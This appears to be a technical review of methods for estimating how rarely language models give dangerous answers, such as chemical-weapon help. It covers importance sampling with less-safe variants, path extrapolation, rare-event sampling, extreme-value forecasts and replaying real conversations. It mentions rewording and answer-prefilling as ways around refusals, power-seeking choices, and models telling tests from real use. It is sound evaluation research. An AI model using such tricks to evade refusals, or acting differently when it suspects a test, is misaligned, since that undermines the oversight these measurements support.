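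Long answers make the weights less stable, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by 10% in a random direction, the weight typically varies by a factor of about seven over 400 tokens and more than 20,000 over 10,000 tokens. This is a problem for chemistry because a full procedure is long, and a bigger one for models that write out pages of reasoning first. Angell and colleagues tested only single-message queries to models without such reasoning, but they explain how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations.

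For each model, they compared candidate variants on 10% of the queries and used the one with the lowest error for every query. But a variant that works well across many kinds of harm may work badly for a chemistry query if the model fails differently on chemistry than on other harms.

### How well the estimates have held up

Importance sampling can be checked against brute-force sampling, but a brute-force estimate from 10,000 answers is itself imprecise. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues give a 95% interval for a measured rate of one in 1,000, but the upper end is misprinted as a number below the lower end. The correct interval for that rate, or ten hits in 10,000 answers, is about 0.48 to 1.8 in 1,000. For a single hit, the interval is about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end. Agreement with brute force at one in 10,000 is therefore weak evidence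 that importance sampling is accurate for any single query, though comparing the two methods across many queries would still reveal a consistent error.

The comparison also leaves out every query for which brute force found nothing. If a query's true probability is one in 100,000, 10,000 answers will include a hit only about 10% of the time, and the measured rate will then be at least ten times the true probability. Brute force therefore overestimates most of the lowest-probability queries that stay in the comparison, and a perfectly accurate method would appear to underestimate them.

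Angell and colleagues raise every estimate below one in a million to that value, because their comparison uses logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined. This choice also affects how inaccurate ordinary sampling looks. If the true probability is one in 10,000 and a small ordinary sample finds nothing, the error counts as hundredfold. With a floor of one in 100 million, it would count as 10,000-fold.

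Some of the estimates are too small to check by sampling the model directly. For one query to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a probability of 5 in a trillion. Confirming that to within 10% would take about 20 trillion sampled answers, while 10,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them would show only that the probability is probably below 3 in 10,000. The estimate means that the original model is extremely unlikely to give the dangerous answers the variant produced. If the original can fail in some other way, the true probability could be much higher. For the same query, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which can't be true because a model that samples at temperature 1 gives every possible answer some probability.

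Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the importance-sampling method as a baseline for their own method. They first estimated how often a tiny model that writes children's stories would turn one opening into a toxic story. About a million ordinary samples included roughly 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Importance sampling, with 14,336 samples per run, gave an average of 1.67 in 100,000 over 40 runs.

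That average is close enough that chance could explain the difference, but single runs varied a lot. The standard deviation between runs was 3.7 in 100,000, compared with a calculated 2.9 in 100,000 for ordinary sampling with the same budget, so importance sampling was slightly worse by this measure. However, only 11% of its runs gave zero, compared with about 84% for ordinary sampling. Its large spread came from occasional runs with very high estimates.

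Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on requests from the benchmark that Angell and colleagues used. For illegal goods, which is probably the closest to chemical synthesis of the three categories in their table, brute force put the probability of a harmful answer at 0.25% and importance sampling put it at 0.57%. But only 0.39% of the answers drawn by importance sampling were harmful, so their variant was barely less safe than the original model. In the other two categories, the variant gave harmful answers less often than the original did. These results suggest that other teams may find the method hard to reproduce, though this wasn't a fair test of a well-chosen variant, and Liu and colleagues had little incentive to tune a rival method.

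### Extrapolating along a path between two models

A related method, logit path extrapolation, uses a whole series of models between the original and the less safe variant. At each token, both models compute their scores for every possible next token, and the software mixes the two sets of scores:

$$z^{(\alpha)}=\alpha\,z^{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,z^{\text{variant}}$$

The mixture is the variant at $\alpha=0$ and the original model at $\alpha=1$. Researchers measure how often it complies at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is still common enough to count. Once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increases, so they extend the line to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

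For example, if the mixture complies 30% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 3% of the time at $\alpha=0.7$, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2, and the forecast at $\alpha=1$ is about one in 1,000. But with only 100 answers at each point, 3% is three compliant answers, and chance could easily have made it one or six. One would lower the forecast to about 6 in 100,000, and six would raise it to about 5 in 1,000. The actual procedure fits the line to more points, which helps, but a small error in the slope still affects the forecast more the further the line is extended.

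The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using HarmBench prompts that the model never answered in 100 tries. They then sampled 100,000 responses to each prompt and separated the prompts the model answered at least once from those it never answered. Path extrapolation predicted which group a prompt belonged to as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses.

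The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts. The test score was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the group with hits gets a higher estimate than one from the group without. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the score would be the same. So the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, which is necessary for estimating deployment risk. A developer could still use the ranking to decide which prompts to sample a million times each.

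Path extrapolation also did much better than importance sampling in this test, but the test used one unadjusted variant of importance sampling, without searching for a better one as Angell and colleagues recommend. The test covers one model with four billion parameters. Its results also depend on a judge raising almost no false alarms, because a single false alarm in 100,000 answers puts a prompt in the wrong group.

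Both methods can miss failures that the variant doesn't share. In the earlier example, the mixtures would mostly give blunt answers, so extrapolating the line would probably give the rate of blunt answers instead of the total. Also, no theory guarantees that the line stays straight. It could bend between the last measured point and $\alpha=1$, and detecting the bend would require the brute-force sampling that the method is meant to avoid.

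### Where these methods came from

Much of this work follows *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which defined the problem of low-probability estimation for language models and introduced a test with known answers. Wu and Hilton used tiny transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers. They set the temperature to 0, so the randomness came from the input, which they drew from eight kinds of text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They then asked how often the model would choose a particular token next.

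The researchers measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce the chosen token even once in most cases. The measured probabilities are themselves imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

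Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with what they call activation extrapolation. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally. Their main version splits the final activations from each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real examples into more than four billion artificial ones. The method counts how many of these would produce the token.

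Importance sampling did better on average than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. The researchers give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the output as random. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work took place, remains more interested in activation extrapolation despite the result.

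Producing a single token from a tiny model is very different from producing a chemical procedure. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic, because a developer could simply filter out a dangerous token. Their practice of testing estimators where the true probability is known does carry over, but few of the later tests on real harmful queries have reference probabilities much below one in 10,000.

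### How to score an estimate

Comparing estimators requires a rule for how bad each error is. Wu and Hilton use

$$D(p,\hat p)=\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

which is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of truth to estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, so the rule punishes false reassurance more. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Because many methods often return zero, they first adjust each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

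Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real user could never make this adjustment, because it requires the true probabilities that the user is trying to find. They propose a family of scoring rules that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Wu and Hilton's rule and ordinary squared error are both limiting cases of this family.

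The choice of rule can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator based on splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. In the ideal case, about 73,000 samples spread over the nine steps would measure the event's probability to within 10%, while brute-force sampling would need 100 billion.

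When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, the splitting method performs better than the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two nearly tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, the older method can perform better because it tends to overestimate. For chemical weapons, underestimates are clearly worse, but a method that usually overestimates isn't much use if nobody knows by how much. The splitting method also has a weakness, since it samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations instead of the real ones.

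### Sampling from the original model

Other recent methods avoid the less safe variant and its weights. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov-chain sampling, in which each new answer is a modified copy of the last one. The software cuts the current answer at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours high scores on whatever they are studying. After many steps, the answers follow a known, tilted version of the model's own distribution,

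$$p_\lambda(x)\propto e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. The researchers combine samples from several tilts and correct for the tilting to recover the original probabilities.

They tried this on another tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it would write text that is very hard to read. When each method used about 400 million tokens, the chain could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could detect. Some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly 100% when the chain ran for twice as long, so they are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

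Readability suits this method because it changes gradually, so the chain can move from easy text to hard text in small steps. Harmfulness usually doesn't change gradually. The StrongREJECT judge scores every refusal 0, so if a chain started from a refusal, the score wouldn't show whether it was getting closer to a dangerous answer. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a smoother substitute for the score, and someone would have to design one for chemistry.

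The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues is meant to spot answers that may turn out dangerous early. It starts many answers at once and pauses at regular checkpoints to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. Suppose 98 of 100 equally weighted unfinished answers look like refusals and two do not. The method might continue with 50 of each, giving each refusal a weight of 0.0196 and each of the others 0.0004. If five of the others end up dangerous, the estimated probability of a dangerous answer is five times 0.0004, or 0.2%.

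The estimate is correct on average regardless of how the method forms the groups, but poor groups make it noisy. The method was less efficient than brute force on the children's-story task when it formed groups using only the harm score. The best versions that also used the model's internal activations were about twice as efficient as brute force, a modest gain for a probability of about one in 100,000.

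A more useful advantage of the weighted ensemble is that researchers can change what counts as dangerous without drawing new samples. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made the event about six and a half times as common. Importance sampling's error rose from 3% to 58%, because it drew from a variant of the model that had specialised in the original kind of story, while the error of most versions of the weighted ensemble stayed below 4%. In chemistry, a researcher might first count only full procedures and later want to include partial disclosures, and samples from a specialised variant would then be misleading.

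### Models that outsiders can only query

Importance sampling and path extrapolation both require the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Companies don't release the weights of their leading models, so outside researchers can't apply either method to the systems that most people use. A company could run the methods on its own models, but others would have to trust its choice of variant, queries and judge.

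Dorman and colleagues argue that outsiders could use their method through an ordinary commercial API, because it needs only the text of a model's answers. This is true in principle, but the API would have to let users submit a partial answer for the model to finish. The version of the weighted ensemble that doesn't use activations has the same requirement. A company may well forbid submitting partial answers on hazardous topics, since choosing how an answer begins is also a way to get around a refusal.

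Outsiders then have to sample a very large number of answers, which is expensive. If a service charges $10 per million tokens and each answer has 500 tokens, a million answers to one query cost $5,000, and doing this for 200 queries costs $1 million. Refusals are short, so they cost less. But a company that monitors for misuse would probably close the account of anyone who asked how to make the same nerve agent a million times, so outsiders would need the company's permission as well as the money.

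### Rewording the query

All of these methods estimate the probability for one exact wording, and a small change in wording can change that probability by more than any measurement error. In the rewording test by Angell and colleagues, one query about spreading prejudice had an estimated probability of about one in a million with Phi-4, but the most successful of its 25 ordinary rewordings had an estimated probability of 19%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for the same query rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

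The highest of 25 noisy estimates will usually be too high, so they checked it with fresh samples. For each of 100 queries, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the effect is real.

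Some rewordings may get more answers because they request less information. In one printed example, the original query contains two questions and the rewording omits the second. The model that wrote the rewordings refused to reword four queries because of biological hazards, so the test leaves out some of the queries most relevant to weapons. A model might respond more consistently to those if its developers trained it on many wordings of each.

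If chemistry queries behave similarly, the estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the chance that a person who wants a particular substance will get a harmful answer. In the Phi-4 example, someone who picked one of the 25 rewordings at random would have at least a 0.76% chance of a harmful answer, even if 24 of them never worked. That is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording, so measuring the original to within 10% would be wasted effort. With a fixed number of answers to sample, it is usually better to sample fewer from each of many wordings, just as it is better to cover many different requests.

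## Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

One wording of a query can be thousands of times as likely as another to get a dangerous answer, so much of the danger in a deployment may come from a few queries that no test included. A developer can measure how much the probability of a dangerous answer varies among the queries it tests, and use that to estimate how high the probability will go in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this in February 2025 and tried it mainly on requests about dangerous substances.

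### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote one question about each of their 19 chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request then wrote 100,000 queries per subject, each meant to get the answer from another model. The researchers discarded queries that contained the key word of the answer, because an attacker who knows that word has less reason to ask.

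They measured the elicitation probability of these queries for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base version of each, before its developers train it to act as an assistant. To check a forecast, they split the queries for a subject into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a separate "deployment" set of 10,000 to 90,000. They used only the test set to forecast the highest probability in the deployment set, then compared the forecast with the measured value.

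The test and deployment queries come from the same pool, so they differ only in number. This isolates the effect of scale, but it leaves out most of the ways real users could surprise a developer.

### Three substitutes for a dangerous answer

Measuring the true probability of a dangerous answer for millions of queries would be very expensive, so Jones and colleagues used three proxies.

Their main proxy is the probability that the model answers with one fixed sentence, word for word. Software can compute this exactly by running the model once over the query and the sentence, without sampling any answers. But the same information worded differently doesn't count, so a model could give a dangerous answer every time and still have a tiny probability of producing that sentence.

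Another proxy is the probability of a single informative keyword, given the query and the part of the sentence before that word. It takes just as little compute and gives much larger probabilities, since the model has only one word left to generate. It is realistic only if users can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves.

The third proxy is the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. It is the closest to what a developer wants to know, and Jones and colleagues describe it as a measure of useful or correct instructions. That description is generous, because the proxy also counts refusals and safety warnings that mention the word and misses correct answers that avoid it. It is the only proxy that requires repeated sampling, so they used it in one smaller experiment.

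### Extending a straight line

The method gives each query a score based on its elicitation probability $p$:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, 50% a score of 0.37, and 99% a score of 4.6. Scores can be any real number, so any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, describes how the highest of many independent scores behaves. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest score approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, for which the probability of a value no higher than $x$ is

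$$F(x)=e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}$$

with constants $\mu$ and $\beta$. The probability of exceeding $x$ is $S(x)=1-F(x)$. When $x$ is large, $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$ is a small number $\epsilon$, and $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ is almost equal to $\epsilon$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln S(x)\approx-\frac{x-\mu}{\beta}$$

which is a straight line in $x$. The method assumes that the scores of individual queries have the same kind of tail, so the share of queries with a score above $\psi$ follows

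$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where $a$ is negative. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the one for which $S=1/n$, so

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

(The paper prints the sign of $b$ the wrong way round in this step.) If $p_n$ is the probability with score $Q(n)$, undoing one of the two logarithms gives

$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=-\frac{1}{a},\quad C=e^{b/a}$$

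This is the power law in the paper. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor.

Suppose that 1% of the queries in a test have an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 0.1% have one above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. The forecast assumes that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten:

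| Number of queries | $-\ln p_n$ | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A straight line through the logarithm of $p$ itself would multiply the probability by 100 at each step. It would reach 100% at 100,000 queries and then give probabilities above 100%, which is one reason to take the logarithm twice.

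The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line, which ten points determine only roughly, with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%. If $\gamma$ is 32% too high or too low and the measured value at 1,000 queries is exactly right, the forecast for 100,000 queries could range from about 0.5% to 4%. The measured value is uncertain too, because only one query in a test of 1,000 is in the top 0.1%.

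Even a perfect line couldn't predict the highest probability exactly, because that depends on which queries arrive. In the example, one query in 100,000 has a probability above 1.7%, but a particular set of 100,000 may contain none or several such queries. In nine sets out of ten, the highest probability would be between about 0.7% and 9%.

### Why the line might be straight

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption by analogy with training. As developers train larger models, the logarithm of the average prediction error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The prediction error is itself a logarithm of a probability. Trying more queries in search of a high probability is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that it may follow a similar law. The analogy makes the method worth trying, but it is only weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

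The theorem is of limited use because it doesn't specify how many queries are enough. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of a 100-query test, which is hardly extreme, but the top 1% of a 1,000-query test.

A distribution can also satisfy the Gumbel condition without having a straight tail. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% begin 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1% begin at 3.09. A line through these two points puts the top one in 100,000 at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. For the top one in a billion, the line gives 7.67 and the true value is 6.00. The line is a decent approximation when extended by two powers of ten but a poor one when extended by six. Its forecasts here are too high, which is the cautious direction, but they would be too low if the tail thinned more slowly than an exponential.

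### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues compare their line with a simpler method, the log-normal baseline. This method fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and calculates the highest score to expect from that distribution. It uses far more data than the line does, but nearly all of that data comes from ordinary queries.

The main measure of accuracy is the log error, the gap between the forecast and the true value in powers of ten. The table gives average log errors for the three kinds of risk.

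| What they forecast | Proxy | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the average log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have been very far off. Even if every forecast in the first group had missed by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to miss by about 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500.

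Some of those large misses may not matter. A model is very unlikely to produce a particular sentence word for word, so many of the probabilities are tiny. A forecast of one in $10^{16}$ when the truth is one in $10^{12}$ has a log error of 4, but both probabilities are too small to be a concern. The average absolute error in these tests was below 0.02, which is only limited reassurance because absolute error is always small when both numbers are close to zero.

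The line's forecasts improved with more test queries, from an average log error of about 2.0 with 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so both are biased, but the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is safer.

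Anthropic's summary of the work highlights a better figure than these averages. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. 100,000 queries allow only one such split, so 19 subjects and four models give at most 76 forecasts for each proxy. With that many forecasts, chance alone leaves the success rate uncertain within a range of roughly 76% to 92%.

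Oddly, the log error is also lower at 90,000 queries than at 80,000 for every test size in the paper's table, although a longer extrapolation should be harder. With 100 test queries, it drops from 1.87 to 1.33. The researchers may have discarded so many queries for some subjects that fewer than 90,000 were left, and the remaining subjects may have been easier. If so, the 86% makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are.

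### How often a query is reliably dangerous

To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers choose a threshold, such as 10%, and find the number of queries $n$ at which the line reaches it. The forecast frequency is $1/n$. In the worked example, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so about one query in 2.6 million would get a dangerous answer more than 10% of the time.

This forecast is much more sensitive to the slope than the forecast of worst-query risk. With the same 32% error, it ranges from one query in about 400,000 to one in 100 million. A small error in a probability therefore becomes a large error in a frequency, which is why the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand, compared with about six for the line.

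Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when a test was expected to contain fewer than one query above the threshold, so it would usually contain none. Developers need a forecast most in this situation. For each subject, they drew 1,000 random test sets, and averaging the forecasts over all the sets roughly halved the line's log error, to 0.38. A developer couldn't benefit from this directly, because 1,000 test sets of 1,000 queries would use nearly all the queries that the forecast is about. But the result suggests that much of the error in a single forecast comes from which queries happen to be in the test.

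The researchers estimated aggregate risk, the chance of at least one dangerous answer, by simulating deployments with randomly drawn elicitation probabilities. They used measured values for ordinary queries and forecast values for the rare queries with the highest probabilities. The simulated deployments had up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers built the larger ones by drawing repeatedly from the same pool of 100,000, so these never contained anything rarer than the worst query in that pool.

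### The test with sampled answers

All these results are for a fixed sentence or a keyword in a fixed position. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword. They used 10,000 queries per subject and sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 where the keyword was very rare. They left out subjects for which one of the first 100 queries already produced the keyword at least half the time, since a developer would not need a forecast for those.

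The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. (The absolute error is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix.) This is much lower than the 1.7 for fixed sentences, but the two are hardly comparable. With 100 answers per query, the smallest measurable rate above zero is 1%, so nonzero hit rates span only two powers of ten. The longest extrapolation was also shorter, from 100 queries to 10,000.

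A fairer comparison is with the simplest forecast, that the worst query in deployment will be no worse than the worst one in the test. That forecast had a log error of 0.47, so the line is clearly more accurate. The line helped most when no test query succeeded half the time but some deployment query did. In those cases, its absolute error was 0.16, compared with 0.57 for the simple forecast, and it correctly predicted a probability above 50% three quarters of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how often the line predicted a probability that high when no deployment query reached it, which a developer would need to know before delaying a release over a forecast.

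Sampling also inflates the highest measured rate. Suppose all 10,000 queries have a true probability of exactly 1% and each gets 100 answers. Most queries will have zero, one or two hits, but the highest count will probably be six or seven, so the worst-query risk will appear to be 6% or 7%. The measured "truth" in this experiment has the same upward bias as the forecast, so comparing them can't reveal it. As with the rewordings, researchers could check the highest-scoring queries with fresh samples before fitting the line.

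Many but not all of the tails looked straight when the researchers plotted the sampled rates. The log error for behaviour frequency was 0.76, about the same as with the keyword proxy. The researchers couldn't use the log-normal baseline here because too many queries had no hits.

Jones and colleagues also used the method to forecast power-seeking and similar choices. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose such an option in multiple-choice questions under each prompt. On individual questions, the line's log error for the worst prompt was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Over groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

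### What the forecasts apply to

The misuse results pool chemistry with biology and average over two models with refusal training and two base versions without it. The paper gives no separate average for chemistry requests to the refusal-trained models, and the line could work better or worse there. Refusal training might lower the chance of getting help for most queries but leave it high for a few, which would change the shape of the tail.

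Several of the target sentences are common knowledge. One resembles a household warning, others are standard laboratory facts, and one question is about the history of a past attack. Developers may have trained a model to refuse requests for a weapon more firmly than requests for encyclopaedia facts, so forecasts for one kind of request may not apply to the other.

Angell and colleagues make the related criticism that the method had so far relied on hand-made substitutes for the probability of harm. They suggest using estimates from importance sampling instead, and Parulekar and Liu suggest using estimates from their own estimator. Jones and colleagues had themselves proposed importance sampling. They also proposed a simpler way to reduce sampling, which is to stop sampling a query once its score is clearly outside the top ten, since only the ten highest scores matter.

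The descriptions of the experiments also mention no output filter, and adding one would change the shape of the tail as well as lower the forecast. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the dangerous answers to every query in the worked example. The two measured probabilities fall to one in 100 million and one in a million, and a line through them gives 0.04% for the worst of 100,000 queries. But if the original line was right, the correct figure is 1% of 1.7%, or about 0.02%, so the tail can't be straight both with and without the filter. The gap grows with the number of queries. At ten million, the line fitted with the filter would exceed 1%, which is impossible if the filter stops 99% of dangerous answers. A developer who trusts the original line should therefore probably forecast the model's own probability and then multiply it by the share of dangerous answers that gets past the filter.

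People who want dangerous help notice which attempts came closest and adjust the next one, so their queries aren't random draws from a fixed pool. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and say they studied only attackers who do not adapt. They hope that past queries will represent future ones well enough for many risks, and they suggest building the test set from earlier use or a small trial release. They also propose updating the forecast continuously during deployment, so that a change in what people ask would show up in the highest scores. This works well for gradual changes, but it won't help if a new attack succeeds before there is any other sign of it.

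The researchers did not compare any forecast with a real deployment, and their longest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000. They say that a full-scale comparison would require millions to billions of queries, and that forecasting so far ahead takes only slightly more extrapolation when both axes are logarithmic. But even on that scale, going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, about twice as many as they tested. In the example with normally distributed scores, the line's error at one in a billion was nearly five times its error at one in 100,000.

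### Predicting the risk of unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues carried out a test in 2026 that avoids the fixed sentences. They used their rewordings of 309 harmful queries, 7,725 in all, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. They put a random 30% in a test set and the other 70% in a deployment set. The aim was to predict the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold $\tau$. If $G(\tau)$ is the share of queries at or below the threshold, this is

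$$1-G(\tau)^n$$

For example, if two of about 2,300 test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is about 58%. The predictions agreed well with the deployment set at different thresholds.

This shows that estimates for individual queries can be combined into a sensible estimate for a whole set, but it doesn't test extrapolation. Angell and colleagues take $G$ directly from the test set instead of fitting a line, so the predicted chance is zero for any threshold above the highest test value. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

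The new queries also closely resembled the tested ones, because a random split almost always puts several of a request's 25 rewordings in the test set. The test set would therefore show whether a model was unusually likely to answer one of the 309 requests. Keeping all rewordings of a request on the same side of the split would be a harder and more informative check, because the forecast would have to predict the risk of requests that had not been tested in any wording.

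### When the test misses a kind of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the straight-line forecast. It tested the method on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, it measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven.

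One example used a small Qwen model, with 250 messages as the test and 2,050 as the deployment. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten), although the deployment was only about eight times as large as the test. Schwarzer and Niekum say they chose this example to illustrate a large error. It was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of messages.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts. One is chance in the ten highest test scores, which affects every model in the same way and usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of $m$ scores as if one query in $m+1$ exceeded it, but on average that score lies further out in the tail. The method also fits the line to the shares and then solves for the score, which makes the line steeper still. With 44 test queries and 891 in deployment, the forecast for a perfectly straight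 tail is on average what one would expect from about 2.7 times as many deployment queries. This may explain much of why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Their bias toward the safer error would then be a by-product of how they fit the line, and a developer could not rely on it as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to correct it.

Curvature in the tail can also distort the forecast, in either direction. The last source of error is a rare kind of query that the test happens to lack, which always lowers the forecast. Suppose that one hazardous query in 10,000 takes an approach that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries will contain no such query about 90% of the time, so the line will describe only the others. In the worked example, it would still forecast 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries, even though about ten of them would succeed half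 the time. Fitting the line differently would not help, because the test contains no information about such queries.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones because of where the queries came from. For each subject, Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries from one set of instructions, so a test of 1,000 was likely to include every common type. Real users write more varied queries. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment queries from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

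Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the source of the queries matters. They generated artificial prompts from the vocabularies of several models and estimated how often each set would make a target model write extremely long or repetitive text. The estimates varied substantially depending on which model's vocabulary was used. They therefore use these probabilities to compare models under fixed conditions, not to estimate what happens in deployment.

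Neither result is about chemistry, and an offensive first word is a very different failure from a synthesis procedure. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the experiment on hazardous substances because doing so would have required releasing material that could be misused. But there is no obvious reason why requests for chemical weapons should be less varied than rude messages. For those requests, a forecast from one generator's queries is more likely to be too low than the 34% rate of underestimates implies.

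Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it on many sets of queries so that its highest scores fall closer to the line, while limiting changes that would make it riskier. On the toxic messages, a version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the total squared error to about a third. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 sets of messages held out of training. The method still requires examples of the rare kinds of query during training, and a model trained against a particular score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. A developer can check for part of the problem with less work by collecting queries from several independent sources, fitting the line to one source, and seeing whether it predicts the worst queries from the others.

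## What records of real use show

Forecasts built on generated queries can miss the kinds of request that only real users send. Developers have better evidence of these requests because they keep records of people's conversations with their models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use such records to predict how often a new model will misbehave. They call the method Deployment Simulation.

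### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the model already in service. They pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message, removing the old model's reply. The candidate model then writes a new one. The researchers use an automated audit to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and GPT-5 Thinking to label each reply for the kinds already known. If the company releases the model, they use GPT-5 Thinking to label real conversations with it in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

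A random sample of real messages contains hazardous requests in roughly the same proportion as real use overall, so the share of replies that the judge flags is a direct forecast of prevalence.

Tests built from real messages are also harder for a model to distinguish from real use. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of items from ordinary test sets.

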